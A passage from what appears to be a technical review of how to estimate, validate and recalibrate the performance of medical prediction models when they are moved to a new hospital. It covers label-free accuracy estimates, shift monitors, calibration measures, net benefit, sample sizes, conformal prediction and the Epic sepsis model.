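Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a similar result for a classifier's own accuracy. Source data and unlabelled target data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if an assumption about the shift also determines the probability of each label given the inputs. Those probabilities are enough to build the best possible classifier for the target, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as building that classifier.

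### Averaging the model's own confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence on the target films. If the mean top-class probability is 0.82, the estimated accuracy is 82%. This assumes that confidence still matches accuracy in the target, which may not be true after a transfer. The method would have overstated accuracy by 22 points on Su and colleagues' new subtypes.

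A variant called difference of confidences starts from the measured source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence between source and target. It allows for overconfidence on the source data but assumes that the model is equally overconfident on the target data. Su and colleagues' network had an accuracy of 91.0% on familiar subtypes, and its average confidence fell by 11.1 points on new ones. This method would therefore estimate an accuracy of 79.9% on the new subtypes, which is still 19 points too high.

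Calibrated probabilities can also be used to estimate measures other than accuracy. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes a method that adds up the predicted probabilities on each side of the threshold. Suppose four patients' films score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. The two flagged films should contain 1.5 ill patients on average, and the other two should contain 0.5, so the estimated sensitivity and precision are both 75%. If a new treatment halves every patient's real risk but the scores don't change, the estimates stay the same. The actual sensitivity is still 75%, but the actual precision is only 37.5%.

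One can estimate AUROC in a similar way, by counting a film with a predicted probability of 0.9 as nine-tenths positive and one-tenth negative. But this approach cannot estimate calibration error, because it assumes that the error is zero.

### Thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs only a count of the films above a certain confidence. On labelled source validation data, it finds a threshold $t$ such that the share of films with confidence $c(X)$ below $t$ equals the model's error rate. The estimated target error is the share of target films below the same threshold:

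$$P_S(c(X)<t)=\mathrm{error}_S, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{error}}_T=P_T(c(X)<t).$$

Suppose a model classifies eight of ten validation films correctly, with these confidences:

0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.72, 0.60.

Two films must fall below the threshold, so 0.75 will do. Ten films from hospital B have these confidences:

0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.79, 0.73, 0.70, 0.64, 0.55.

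Six are above 0.75, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%. Average confidence would give 80%, and difference of confidences would give 73%.

The two films below the threshold at hospital A are not necessarily the two the model got wrong. ATC assumes only that the share of films below the threshold still matches the share the model gets wrong at hospital B, so it should not be used to decide which individual films to trust.

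Garg and colleagues compared the methods on many image and text datasets. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on source data. LIVING-17 groups ImageNet classes into 17 broad categories, and some subtypes can be held back for testing.

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to newly collected images | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
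| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| LIVING-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| LIVING-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate of the three in each case, but its error on new subtypes was too large for its estimates to be of much use. In a simplified model, Garg and colleagues found that ATC stayed exact when a misleading cue became more or less common, but overestimated accuracy when the range of the genuine cue shrank. Milder disease at hospital B could have a similar effect.

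ATC estimates only accuracy, which is a poor guide to ranking quality when a disease is rare. The estimate does give some indirect evidence about calibration. In the example above, average confidence is 80% and estimated accuracy is 60%. If that estimate is right, the top-class calibration error is at least 0.20, because the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy cannot be smaller than the difference between their averages. The error could be much larger if the model is overconfident in some predictions and underconfident in others.

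Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, extends this link to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. In a simplified version of these networks, the target accuracy determines the single temperature that restores calibration. One temperature chosen using target labels worked on all five real graphs that Bahi tested, but temperatures based on label-free accuracy estimates were unreliable.

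### Agreement between models

The most direct way to estimate error from disagreement between classifiers is to train two copies of a network with different random seeds and use how often they disagree as the estimated error rate. This requires no target labels but, like average confidence, depends on calibration in the target. In Garg and colleagues' tests, the method's accuracy estimate for LIVING-17's new subtypes was off by 23.5 points.

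Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a more useful regularity across hundreds of networks. On many pairs of image collections, a network's accuracy in the target follows a straight line when plotted against its accuracy at the source. Agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line. The fit is best after a probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts each proportion to a position on the normal curve:

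$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{accuracy}_T) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{accuracy}_S)+b.$$

Agreement between models can be measured in both domains without target labels, so it can be used to estimate $a$ and $b$. For photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network with 90% accuracy on clear photographs, this line gives an estimated accuracy of 81% on foggy ones. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80%.

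The method includes a check that also needs no labels. If the agreement points do not lie close to a line, the accuracies probably don't either. On Camelyon17, the lymph node tissue from five hospitals, the line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement and 26% of the variation in accuracy. The best version of the method was off from the true accuracy there by 5.5 points on average, compared with 11.9 for ATC. The check relies on an observed pattern, not a theorem, so the agreement points could still lie close to a line in a target where the labels had changed.

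Baek and colleagues' method needs at least three models, though these can be checkpoints from a single training run. The two lines matched for neural networks but not for random forests or other kinds of classifier. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to fine-tuned foundation models, using different base models and randomly initialized heads to make the classifiers diverse enough.

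*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) describes how disagreement can also give an upper bound on target error. The method trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source films and disagree with it on target films. If the model's source error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source films and 15% of target films, the bound is $10\%+15\%-2\%=23\%$, plus a term for sampling error.

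The bound holds if the true labels disagree with the model's predictions no more than the critic does, so it depends on finding a critic that disagrees enough. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that a poor search for a critic makes the bound look tighter and may make it invalid.

### Reweighting the source cases

Reweighting labelled source cases to match the target can estimate AUROC and calibration error as well as accuracy, because every case keeps its label. But the weights depend on the kind of shift.

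Suppose 20% of hospital A's patients are ill, and a model flags films with a certain shadow. The shadow appears on 80% of ill patients' films and 10% of healthy patients' films, so 24% of A's films have it. At hospital B, 45% of films have it.

Under covariate shift, films with the shadow get a weight of $0.45/0.24=1.88$ and the others get $0.55/0.76=0.72$. Under label shift, the figures of 80% and 10% also hold at B, so its prevalence $\pi$ must satisfy $0.8\pi+0.1(1-\pi)=0.45$, which gives 50%. Ill patients get a weight of $0.5/0.2=2.5$ and healthy ones get $0.5/0.8=0.63$. If A's model gives the correct source risks of 0.67 and 0.05, the two assumptions lead to these estimates:

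| Estimate for hospital B | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 33% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 85% |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.17 |

The films are the same in both columns. Accuracy and AUROC barely change with the assumption, but the probabilities are perfectly calibrated under one and far too low under the other. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no method can be right under both kinds of shift unless we know which has occurred.

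For label shift, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, developed a reweighted estimate of calibration error that approaches the true value as the samples grow. Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, allow a more flexible shift, in which both the mix of age groups and the prevalence in each group can change. Their method assumes that, within each age group, ill patients have the same distribution of features in both domains, and so do healthy patients. It estimates the ROC curve and AUROC with confidence intervals.

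Reweighting cannot make up for kinds of film that hospital A never had. It can also fail when a change in patients coincides with a fault in the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most existing methods do not handle this combination.

| Method | What must hold in the target | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Confidence matches accuracy on average | Accuracy |
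| Summed probabilities | The probabilities are calibrated | Accuracy, sensitivity, precision, AUROC |
| ATC | The source threshold leaves the right share of films below it | Accuracy |
| Agreement | Agreement and accuracy follow the same line | Accuracy |
| Reweighting | The assumed kind of shift is the real one, and the source has similar cases | Accuracy, AUROC, calibration error |

### MOVAL

A confidence-based estimate can be right about overall accuracy but badly wrong about precision for a rare disease. Suppose a model classifies 90 films as healthy and is correct on 95% of them, and classifies ten as ill and is correct on 45%. Its overall accuracy is 90%. If scaling with a single temperature brings average confidence to 90% in both groups, the estimated accuracy is correct, but the estimated precision for the disease is 90% when the true value is 45%.

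*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool for estimating a model's performance without target labels. MOVAL fits separate calibration parameters for each predicted class on source validation data, then applies them unchanged to the target data. It can adapt temperature scaling, difference of confidences and average thresholded confidence (ATC) to use class-specific parameters. Its ensemble version averages the calibrated probabilities from three estimators.

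They tested it on three classification tasks with 197 shifts in all. Two tasks used small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For these, they made some classes as much as 100 times rarer than others in training and artificially corrupted the test images. For the third task, they trained a classifier on one collection to distinguish seven kinds of skin lesion, then tested it on seven collections from other institutions. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points. For measures such as sensitivity, the error is an average over classes.

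| Measure | Best existing method | MOVAL ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |
| F1 score | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| AUROC | 10.3 | 8.1 |

MOVAL improved every estimate, but only its accuracy estimate was close enough to plausibly replace labels. The eight-point error in its AUROC estimate is about as large as the losses the estimate would need to detect, such as the 7 to 13 points lost between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Its sensitivity estimate is typically off by 16 points, so a hospital would learn little from it about how many cases a model misses.

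Estimates were better for segmentation, the task of outlining organs or lesions. The average error in the estimated F1 score fell from 7.1 to 3.4 points for heart scans and from 16.1 to 7.7 points for prostate and brain scans. But for sensitivity on the heart scans, the ensemble was no better than the best existing method.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes of scanner or imaging protocol. They advise against relying on it when the patient population or the meaning of the labels has changed, and recommend a small labelled sample if the shift may be severe. They describe its precision estimates as only indicative when the disease is very rare or its prevalence has changed. They did not test estimates of calibration error.

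### When the data change but the model does not get worse

A hospital can detect a change in its films more easily than it can estimate the model's performance, but many changes do no harm. If B starts to see many more young, healthy patients whom the model always classifies correctly, its films will look very different, but accuracy will rise.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tried to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. They studied TabPFN and TabICL, two foundation models for tables of data, which take a set of labelled rows as context and classify new rows without further training. Their monitor, CALD, works in three steps:

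1. It briefly fine-tunes the model's final layers to contradict the model's own predictions on a batch of new cases, while still fitting a small labelled set from the source, called the anchor.
2. It records the loss on the anchor afterwards. Contradicting predictions on familiar cases interferes with fitting the anchor, so the loss stays fairly high. On unfamiliar cases there is less interference and the loss is lower.
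3. It raises an alarm if the loss is lower than in nearly all earlier runs on batches of source data.

Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other detectors on 14 datasets and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. The table shows how often three monitors raised an alarm on some of these datasets. The distribution test compares the model's features in the two domains without regard to accuracy.

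| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Distribution test | CALD with TabPFN | CALD with TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| Camelyon17 | −8.9 | 100% | 19% | 100% |
| UCI Heart Disease | −15.6 | 100% | 71% | 71% |

On Adult Income, 12 of the 15 other detectors raised an alarm essentially every time, even though the model had become more accurate. CALD raised no alarm there, but it gave false alarms on the diabetes data and, with TabPFN, missed most of the harm on Camelyon17. The comparison favours CALD somewhat because Nguyen and colleagues chose its learning rate for each dataset using known shifted data, although a fixed rate gave similar average results.

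They also prove that no monitor of this kind can track harm perfectly. Accuracy changes only if cases move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, and finding that region in the target data requires labels. A monitor that uses only features will also respond to movements that don't affect accuracy.

A model's performance can also decline without a clear signal in its inputs. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health classifier whose precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while monitors of 22 input features gave only the sporadic alerts expected from noise. A detector that used the true outcomes caught the decline soon after it began when labels were available immediately, but it never raised an alarm during the simulation when labels were delayed as long as mental-health outcomes typically are.

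### Alarms and where to spend labels

A shift alarm is most useful as a reason to investigate. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services that predicts which chronic patients will need hospital care. In mid-2023, monitoring detected a change in the recorded values of lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood tests. This input had little importance in the model, so the change did not materially affect its predictions, but a similar change in a more important input could have. Clalit knew from the alarm which measurement to check. The predictions could still have been wrong if there had been no alarm.

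Label-free estimates can also help a hospital choose which cases to label first. In the shadow example, 67% of hospital B's patients with the shadow are ill if the change is covariate shift, and 89% if it is label shift. Among 50 such patients, about 33 would be ill under covariate shift and 44 under label shift. Confirming those 50 diagnoses would give the hospital good evidence about which estimate to believe, but thousands more unlabelled films could not provide that evidence.

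Unlabelled films remain useful once some have been labelled. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines 20, 50 or 100 labelled cases with 1,000 unlabelled ones to estimate accuracy, AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE) for several classifiers at once. In its main tests, both sets of cases come from the same distribution, so hospital B would need to label its own films rather than use A's. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops estimates of sensitivity, the false-positive rate and AUROC that also allow for covariate shift between the labelled and unlabelled cases. These estimates would suit a hospital that has diagnoses mainly for its sicker patients, provided that patients with the same inputs have the same risk whether or not they were diagnosed.

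## Testing a transferred model on labelled target cases

Once hospital B has confirmed diagnoses for some of its own patients, it can measure the model's ranking and calibration directly through external validation. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) defines this as applying a model unchanged, with no refitting, to new, relevant data and measuring how accurate its predictions are.

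### Running the test

The test cases should resemble the patients for whom the hospital plans to use the model. Existing datasets are convenient but often too narrow. UK Biobank, for example, enrolled only people aged 40 to 69, so after a test on its records it is still uncertain how well the model performs on younger or older patients. The inputs also have to be available when staff need the prediction. A model that surgeons consult before an operation can't use measurements taken during it.

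Hospital B should then freeze the whole system, including the decision threshold and the code that prepares the inputs. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features* (2026) describes a strict version of this for a model of recovery from septic shock. The researchers applied the same preprocessing and threshold to a second intensive care database, without retraining the model, recalibrating it or reselecting its inputs.

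If B also wants to fine-tune the model or choose a threshold, it needs separate labelled cases for that, because a model tends to perform better on the cases used to tune it. All the films from one patient should stay on the same side of the split, since a model tuned on one of them may perform unusually well on the others.

The results should include AUROC, calibration and performance at the intended threshold, each with a confidence interval. Riley and colleagues consider a calibration plot essential. It has predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed risk on the vertical axis, drawn as a smooth curve. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Their example is a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, fitted on 2,188 patients and tested on 38,642 others. Its AUROC was 0.81, and the total number of deaths was within about 1% of the prediction. The curve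 stayed close to the diagonal up to a predicted risk of 15%, but above 20% the model overestimated risk.

Dividing the patients into ten equal groups would have hidden most of that error, because nine of the groups had predictions below 20%. But the error may matter little if doctors' decisions depend on risks between 5% and 10%, where the model was well calibrated.

Many hospitals use prediction models without knowing how well calibrated they are. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), a systematic review, found calibration assessments for only about a third of the implemented models it covered.

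### Fitting the intercept and slope

Two numbers summarise the plot. To find the calibration slope, an analyst fits a logistic regression that predicts the observed outcome from the model's own logit:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A slope $b$ below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. With $a=0$ and $b=0.72$, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a real risk of 83%, and a prediction of 10% to a real risk of 17%.

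To find the calibration intercept, the analyst refits the regression with $b$ fixed at 1. The fitted $a$ is then the single amount to add to every logit so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. A negative value means the predictions are too high overall. Statisticians also call this quantity calibration-in-the-large. If the analyst estimates the slope $b$ as well, $a$ gives the shift only for patients with a predicted risk of 50%, whose logit is zero, and there may be few of them.

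Neither the calibration intercept nor the slope is enough to judge calibration alone. The heart attack model had a nearly perfect intercept of 0.02, but its slope was 0.72 instead of the ideal 1. Riley and colleagues also tested a model of breast cancer recurrence with a close to ideal slope of 1.10, but found 27% more recurrences than it had predicted.

### A radiation pneumonitis model at a second hospital

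Radiotherapy for lung cancer can inflame the lungs, a complication called radiation pneumonitis. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, developed a model that predicts it from nine inputs, including age, radiation dose and two blood markers of inflammation. They then applied the model unchanged to patients at another centre.

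| Measure | Original hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 580 | 100 |
| Patients with pneumonitis | 178 (31%) | 25 (25%) |
| AUROC | 0.708 | 0.718 |
| Brier score | 0.215 | 0.207 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −1.043 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1.133 |

The intercept of −1.04 shows that the predicted risks were far too high at the second hospital, although AUROC and the Brier score showed no damage from the move. A prediction of 40% has a logit of −0.41, and subtracting 1.04 gives −1.45, which is a probability of 19%. A doctor using that prediction would tell patients that their risk was about twice as high as it was. The Brier score improved only because pneumonitis was less common at the second hospital, where a constant forecast of 25% would have scored 0.188, better than the model.

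The reported intercept probably comes from a regression with a free slope, because Chen and colleagues give a calibration intercept of 1.80 for an older model in the same study, but re-estimating only that model's intercept changed it by 3.00. Using the slope of 1.133 as well changes the 40% to 18%, which hardly affects the conclusion.

The cause of the overestimation is less clear. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the lower rate of pneumonitis at the second hospital, but under label shift, a fall from 31% to 25% would move the logits by only 0.28. Another possible cause is that the two outcomes were given equal weight during fitting, which would centre predictions near 50%. Chen and colleagues' equation for a refitted model that uses only the average radiation dose to the lungs gives a patient with the original hospital's average dose a 47% risk, although only 31% of patients there had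 pneumonitis. Predictions centred near 50% would need a shift of −0.81 at the original hospital, and adding the −0.28 for the lower rate at the second hospital brings the total to −1.09, close to the reported −1.04. If equal weighting is the cause, most of the error was there before the transfer. Hospital B can check by asking for the model's calibration on source patients who were not used to fit it.

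The size of the error is also uncertain because there were only 25 cases of pneumonitis. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.576 to 0.831, so the ranking could be much worse than it was at the original hospital. The margin of error on the intercept is about 0.5 either way by a standard approximation, so a predicted risk of 40% could correspond to a real risk anywhere from 13% to 28%. The slope could lie between about 0.5 and 1.8. The study is good evidence that the model overestimated risk, but weak evidence for its suggestion that adjusting the intercept might be enough to correct this.

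### Whether the predictions improve decisions

Net benefit measures what a model adds at the threshold where the hospital will act. If staff act on every predicted risk of at least $t$,

$$\mathrm{NB} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t},$$

where $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of patients rightly and wrongly selected out of $N$. The last factor is the ratio of harm to benefit behind the threshold, or 1/9 at a threshold of 10%. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, and treating everybody has a net benefit of $\pi-(1-\pi)\,t/(1-t)$, where $\pi$ is the share of patients with the outcome.

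Some researchers report the average loss at the threshold instead of net benefit. If a missed case counts as a loss of 1 and an unnecessary intervention as a loss of $t/(1-t)$, the average loss per patient is $\pi-\mathrm{NB}$, so the model with the higher net benefit also has the lower average loss.

In the pneumonitis study, acting means taking extra precautions, such as stricter limits on the dose to the lungs. The first column of results below comes from Chen and colleagues, and the second follows from the 25% rate of pneumonitis.

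| Threshold | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of precautions for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.168 | 0.167 |
| 15% | 0.119 | 0.118 |
| 25% | 0.023 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues report a positive net benefit for thresholds from about 5% to 29%. At 10% and 15%, however, taking precautions with every patient would work almost as well as using the model. The model's overestimation of risk is a likely reason, because almost every patient passes a low threshold when the predicted risks are too high.

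Miscalibration doesn't always have this effect. At every threshold, the heart attack model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone, despite its slope of 0.72. Riley and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on the range of thresholds with clinicians and patients before the analysis, so that nobody can pick the range in which a model looks best.

### How many labels are enough

A simple event rate gives a first idea of the numbers involved. If the true rate is $\pi$, an estimate from $n$ cases has a 95% margin of about

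$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{n}}.$$

For a rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 200 cases and 9 points with 40. A group that makes up a fifth of hospital B's patients supplies only about 40 of 200 randomly chosen cases, too few to tell a rate of 10% from one of 18%. To check the group, B needs a separate sample of it, and must then weight the results back to the real mix of patients before calculating overall figures. Estimating sensitivity takes even more cases, because it depends only on patients who are ill. With 200 cases and a 10% rate, about 20 patients are ill, so a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of about 18 points.

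In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) recommended at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) treat such rules only as a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the predictions are spread. They advise setting a target width for the confidence interval of each measure, calculating how many cases each target requires, and taking the largest number.

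Researchers calculated how many patients were needed to test a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate, an outcome that affected 43% of patients. Estimating AUROC required 347 patients, the ratio of observed to expected events 423, and the calibration slope 949, including 408 who deteriorated. Testing calibration therefore required nearly three times as many patients as testing ranking. The researchers also simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model on 100 patients. At a predicted risk of 90%, the observed rate on the fitted curves ranged from about 60% to 100%.

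Rarer outcomes require larger samples. For $n$ cases and an outcome rate of $\pi$, the standard error of the logarithm of the observed-to-expected ratio is $\sqrt{(1-\pi)/(n\pi)}$. Measuring the ratio to within roughly 20% takes about 130 cases when the outcome rate is 43%, but about 900 when it is 10%.

These calculations assume that researchers already know roughly how well the model will perform. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, allow for uncertainty about that. They used results from other regions of the UK to calculate that, for the same COVID-19 model, 1,181 patients would give a 90% chance of meeting every precision target. Without the target for the slope, 522 would be enough. The larger sample would add only 8.8% to the expected gain in net benefit, so they settled on 522.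 That reasoning suits a hospital deciding whether to adopt a model, but the case for the larger sample is stronger if doctors will quote the probabilities to patients.

### Getting more from a few labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels for each case. With a few hundred labelled target cases, it can guarantee a minimum coverage, which is the share of sets that contain the true label. In the split version, hospital B measures how poorly each labelled case's true label fits the model's output. For 90% coverage with 200 cases, it takes the 181st smallest of these values as the threshold. The set for a new patient includes every label that fits at least that well. The guarantee holds on average, even for a poor model, as long as the labelled and new cases come from the same population. Coverage can still be low for a small group, as it was for the waterbirds on land.

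Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, split the labelled target cases in two. They use the first part to train an audit model, which predicts whether the original model's answer will be right, and the second to set the threshold. When the audit model predicts a mistake, the patient tends to get a larger prediction set. They tested the method on Camelyon17 lymph node images, with 10% of the target cases from a new hospital and between 200 and 2,000 labels. Standard conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall but fell well short on cases where the original model was unreliable. Auditing raised coverage for those cases without making the sets much larger on average. The audit model is hard to train when labels are very scarce, and splitting them leaves even fewer for training.

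Prediction-powered inference uses a few labels to correct an average of many predictions. To estimate how common a disease is from $N$ unlabelled and $n$ labelled cases, it calculates

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\tilde{x}_j$ are the unlabelled inputs, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the labelled inputs and their outcomes. If the predictions average 0.34 on 10,000 unlabelled slides, and the outcomes on 100 labelled slides average 0.16 higher than the predictions, the estimate is 0.34 + 0.16 = 0.50. The labelled slides remove the model's bias from the estimate, and the unlabelled slides reduce the sampling noise if the model predicts reasonably well.

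A model from another domain may predict too poorly to help, even with a correction calculated from labelled target cases. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, therefore use the target labels to adapt the model as well. They divide the labelled cases into parts, adapt the model on all but one part and calculate the correction on the part left out. They repeat this for each part, so no case is used to correct a model that was trained on it. At two Camelyon17 hospitals, where half the images showed tumour, the original model's average prediction was 0.339. With 100 labels, the new method's squared error was 72% of the error from using the labels alone, compared with 84% for an established version without adaptation. Matching the new method's error with labels alone would take about 139 labels.

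Their guarantee that the method does no harm applies only to large samples. When they ranked 20 chatbots from a small number of human judgments, the prediction-powered estimates became unstable. Hospital B could compare the estimated disease rate with the model's average prediction to see whether the predicted risks are too high or too low overall, but that comparison would not show whether they are too extreme.

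### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, offers American hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. The first version used the same coefficients at every hospital. External validations, including one published in 2021, found that its ranking quality varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model did worse than chance in at least one test.

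Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), it is an ensemble of decision trees trained on local data and uses the Sepsis-3 definition. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports a test on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, but precision was low and staff received many alerts.

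A model that ranks cases well can easily have low precision when the outcome is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a threshold catches 80% of them while flagging 10% of the others. The model raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, a precision of 14%. AUROC alone would not show a hospital how many false alerts to expect.

The study of the second version recommends that each hospital run its own validation. Local training makes this more important, because two hospitals with "version 2" may be using quite different models, and a good result at one is weak evidence of how well the model works at the other. Testers also have to decide what counts as a case. A sepsis model produces new scores throughout a stay, and testers can evaluate every score or only each patient's highest. The two methods can give different results because a longer stay offers more chances for a high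 score.

### Repeating the test

Riley and colleagues call a model "never completely validated", because its performance can vary between settings and over time. If better care lowers patients' real risks, a model's predictions become too high, which they call calibration drift. The COVID-19 model had performed well on 8,239 patients in London, but they thought it needed to be validated again after vaccines were introduced.

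Frequent checks on small samples cause false alarms. If hospital B tests calibration every month and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Pooling several months of cases or setting a stricter limit reduces that risk but delays the detection of real drift. Slow outcomes can also delay detection. Chen and colleagues counted pneumonitis up to six months after radiotherapy, so a fault in their model could affect half a year of patients before the first patient's results were complete.

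### When predictions change the outcomes

Results collected after doctors start to use a model can be misleading, because the doctors' decisions affect the outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital decides not to treat patients who are unlikely to live six months, to spare them the side effects. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients would have benefited most.

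Suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 70% chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a 50% chance with radiotherapy or 30% without it. When everyone receives radiotherapy, the model's AUROC for survival is 0.60. After the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, the AUROC rises to 0.70. The model seems to have improved, although 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

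Calibration would reveal a change here, because the model predicts 50% survival for a group in which only 30% now survive. But a beneficial model can also look miscalibrated. If doctors give patients with a 40% risk of a heart attack a preventive drug that halves that risk, the model will appear to overestimate their risk. Lowering the predictions to 20% might then put those patients below the threshold for receiving the drug that protects them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed anyone's outcome, either because the treatment stayed the same or because the change in treatment had no effect.

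Their proofs cover a simple case where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. The objection also applies mainly to data gathered after doctors start acting on the scores. Hospital B can avoid that problem by testing the frozen model on past records, or by running it for a while without showing anyone its output. Either test can show whether the probabilities are right under B's existing care, which B needs to know before relying on them.

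Testing the model on labelled target cases cannot establish that acting on its probabilities will help patients. To test that, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers give randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. If a trial isn't feasible, hospital B can track treatments and outcomes alongside the scores, but comparing the periods before and after launch will also pick up any other change in care.

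## Recalibrating a model for the target

A labelled test may show that the model ranks hospital B's patients well but gives them the wrong probabilities. B can then recalibrate the model by fitting a function that turns its scores into better probabilities, without changing the network. A more flexible function can correct more kinds of error, but it needs more labelled cases.

### Corrections that use target labels

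Let $z$ be the model's logit for a patient, $p$ the predicted probability and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ the sigmoid. The table starts with the corrections that need the fewest labels and ends with refitting, which goes beyond recalibration because it changes the model itself.

| Correction | New probability | What it can fix | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | $\sigma(z+a)$ | Risks too high or too low overall | None |
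| Temperature scaling | $\sigma(z/T)$ | Risks too extreme or too moderate | None for a single outcome |
| Platt scaling | $\sigma(bz+a)$ | Both of these faults | None if $b>0$ |
| Isotonic regression | $g(p)$, where $g$ never decreases | Errors that vary along the scale | Can create ties |
| Refitting | $\sigma(v^\top h+c)$, with new weights $v$ on the inputs or features $h$ | Wrong weights on particular inputs | Can reorder patients |

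An intercept and a temperature are each a single number, usually fitted by minimising log loss, but they correct different errors. Suppose every patient's real odds are half what the model predicts. Adding $a=\log 0.5=-0.69$ to each logit corrects every prediction, turning 60% into 43%. Temperature scaling could not do this, because it leaves 50% unchanged and moves predictions on either side in opposite directions. Now suppose that patients with a predicted risk of 95% have a real risk of 85%, and an equal number with a predicted risk of 5% have a real risk of 15%. The average prediction is already right, so the fitted intercept would be zero, but a temperature of $T=1.7$ corrects both groups.

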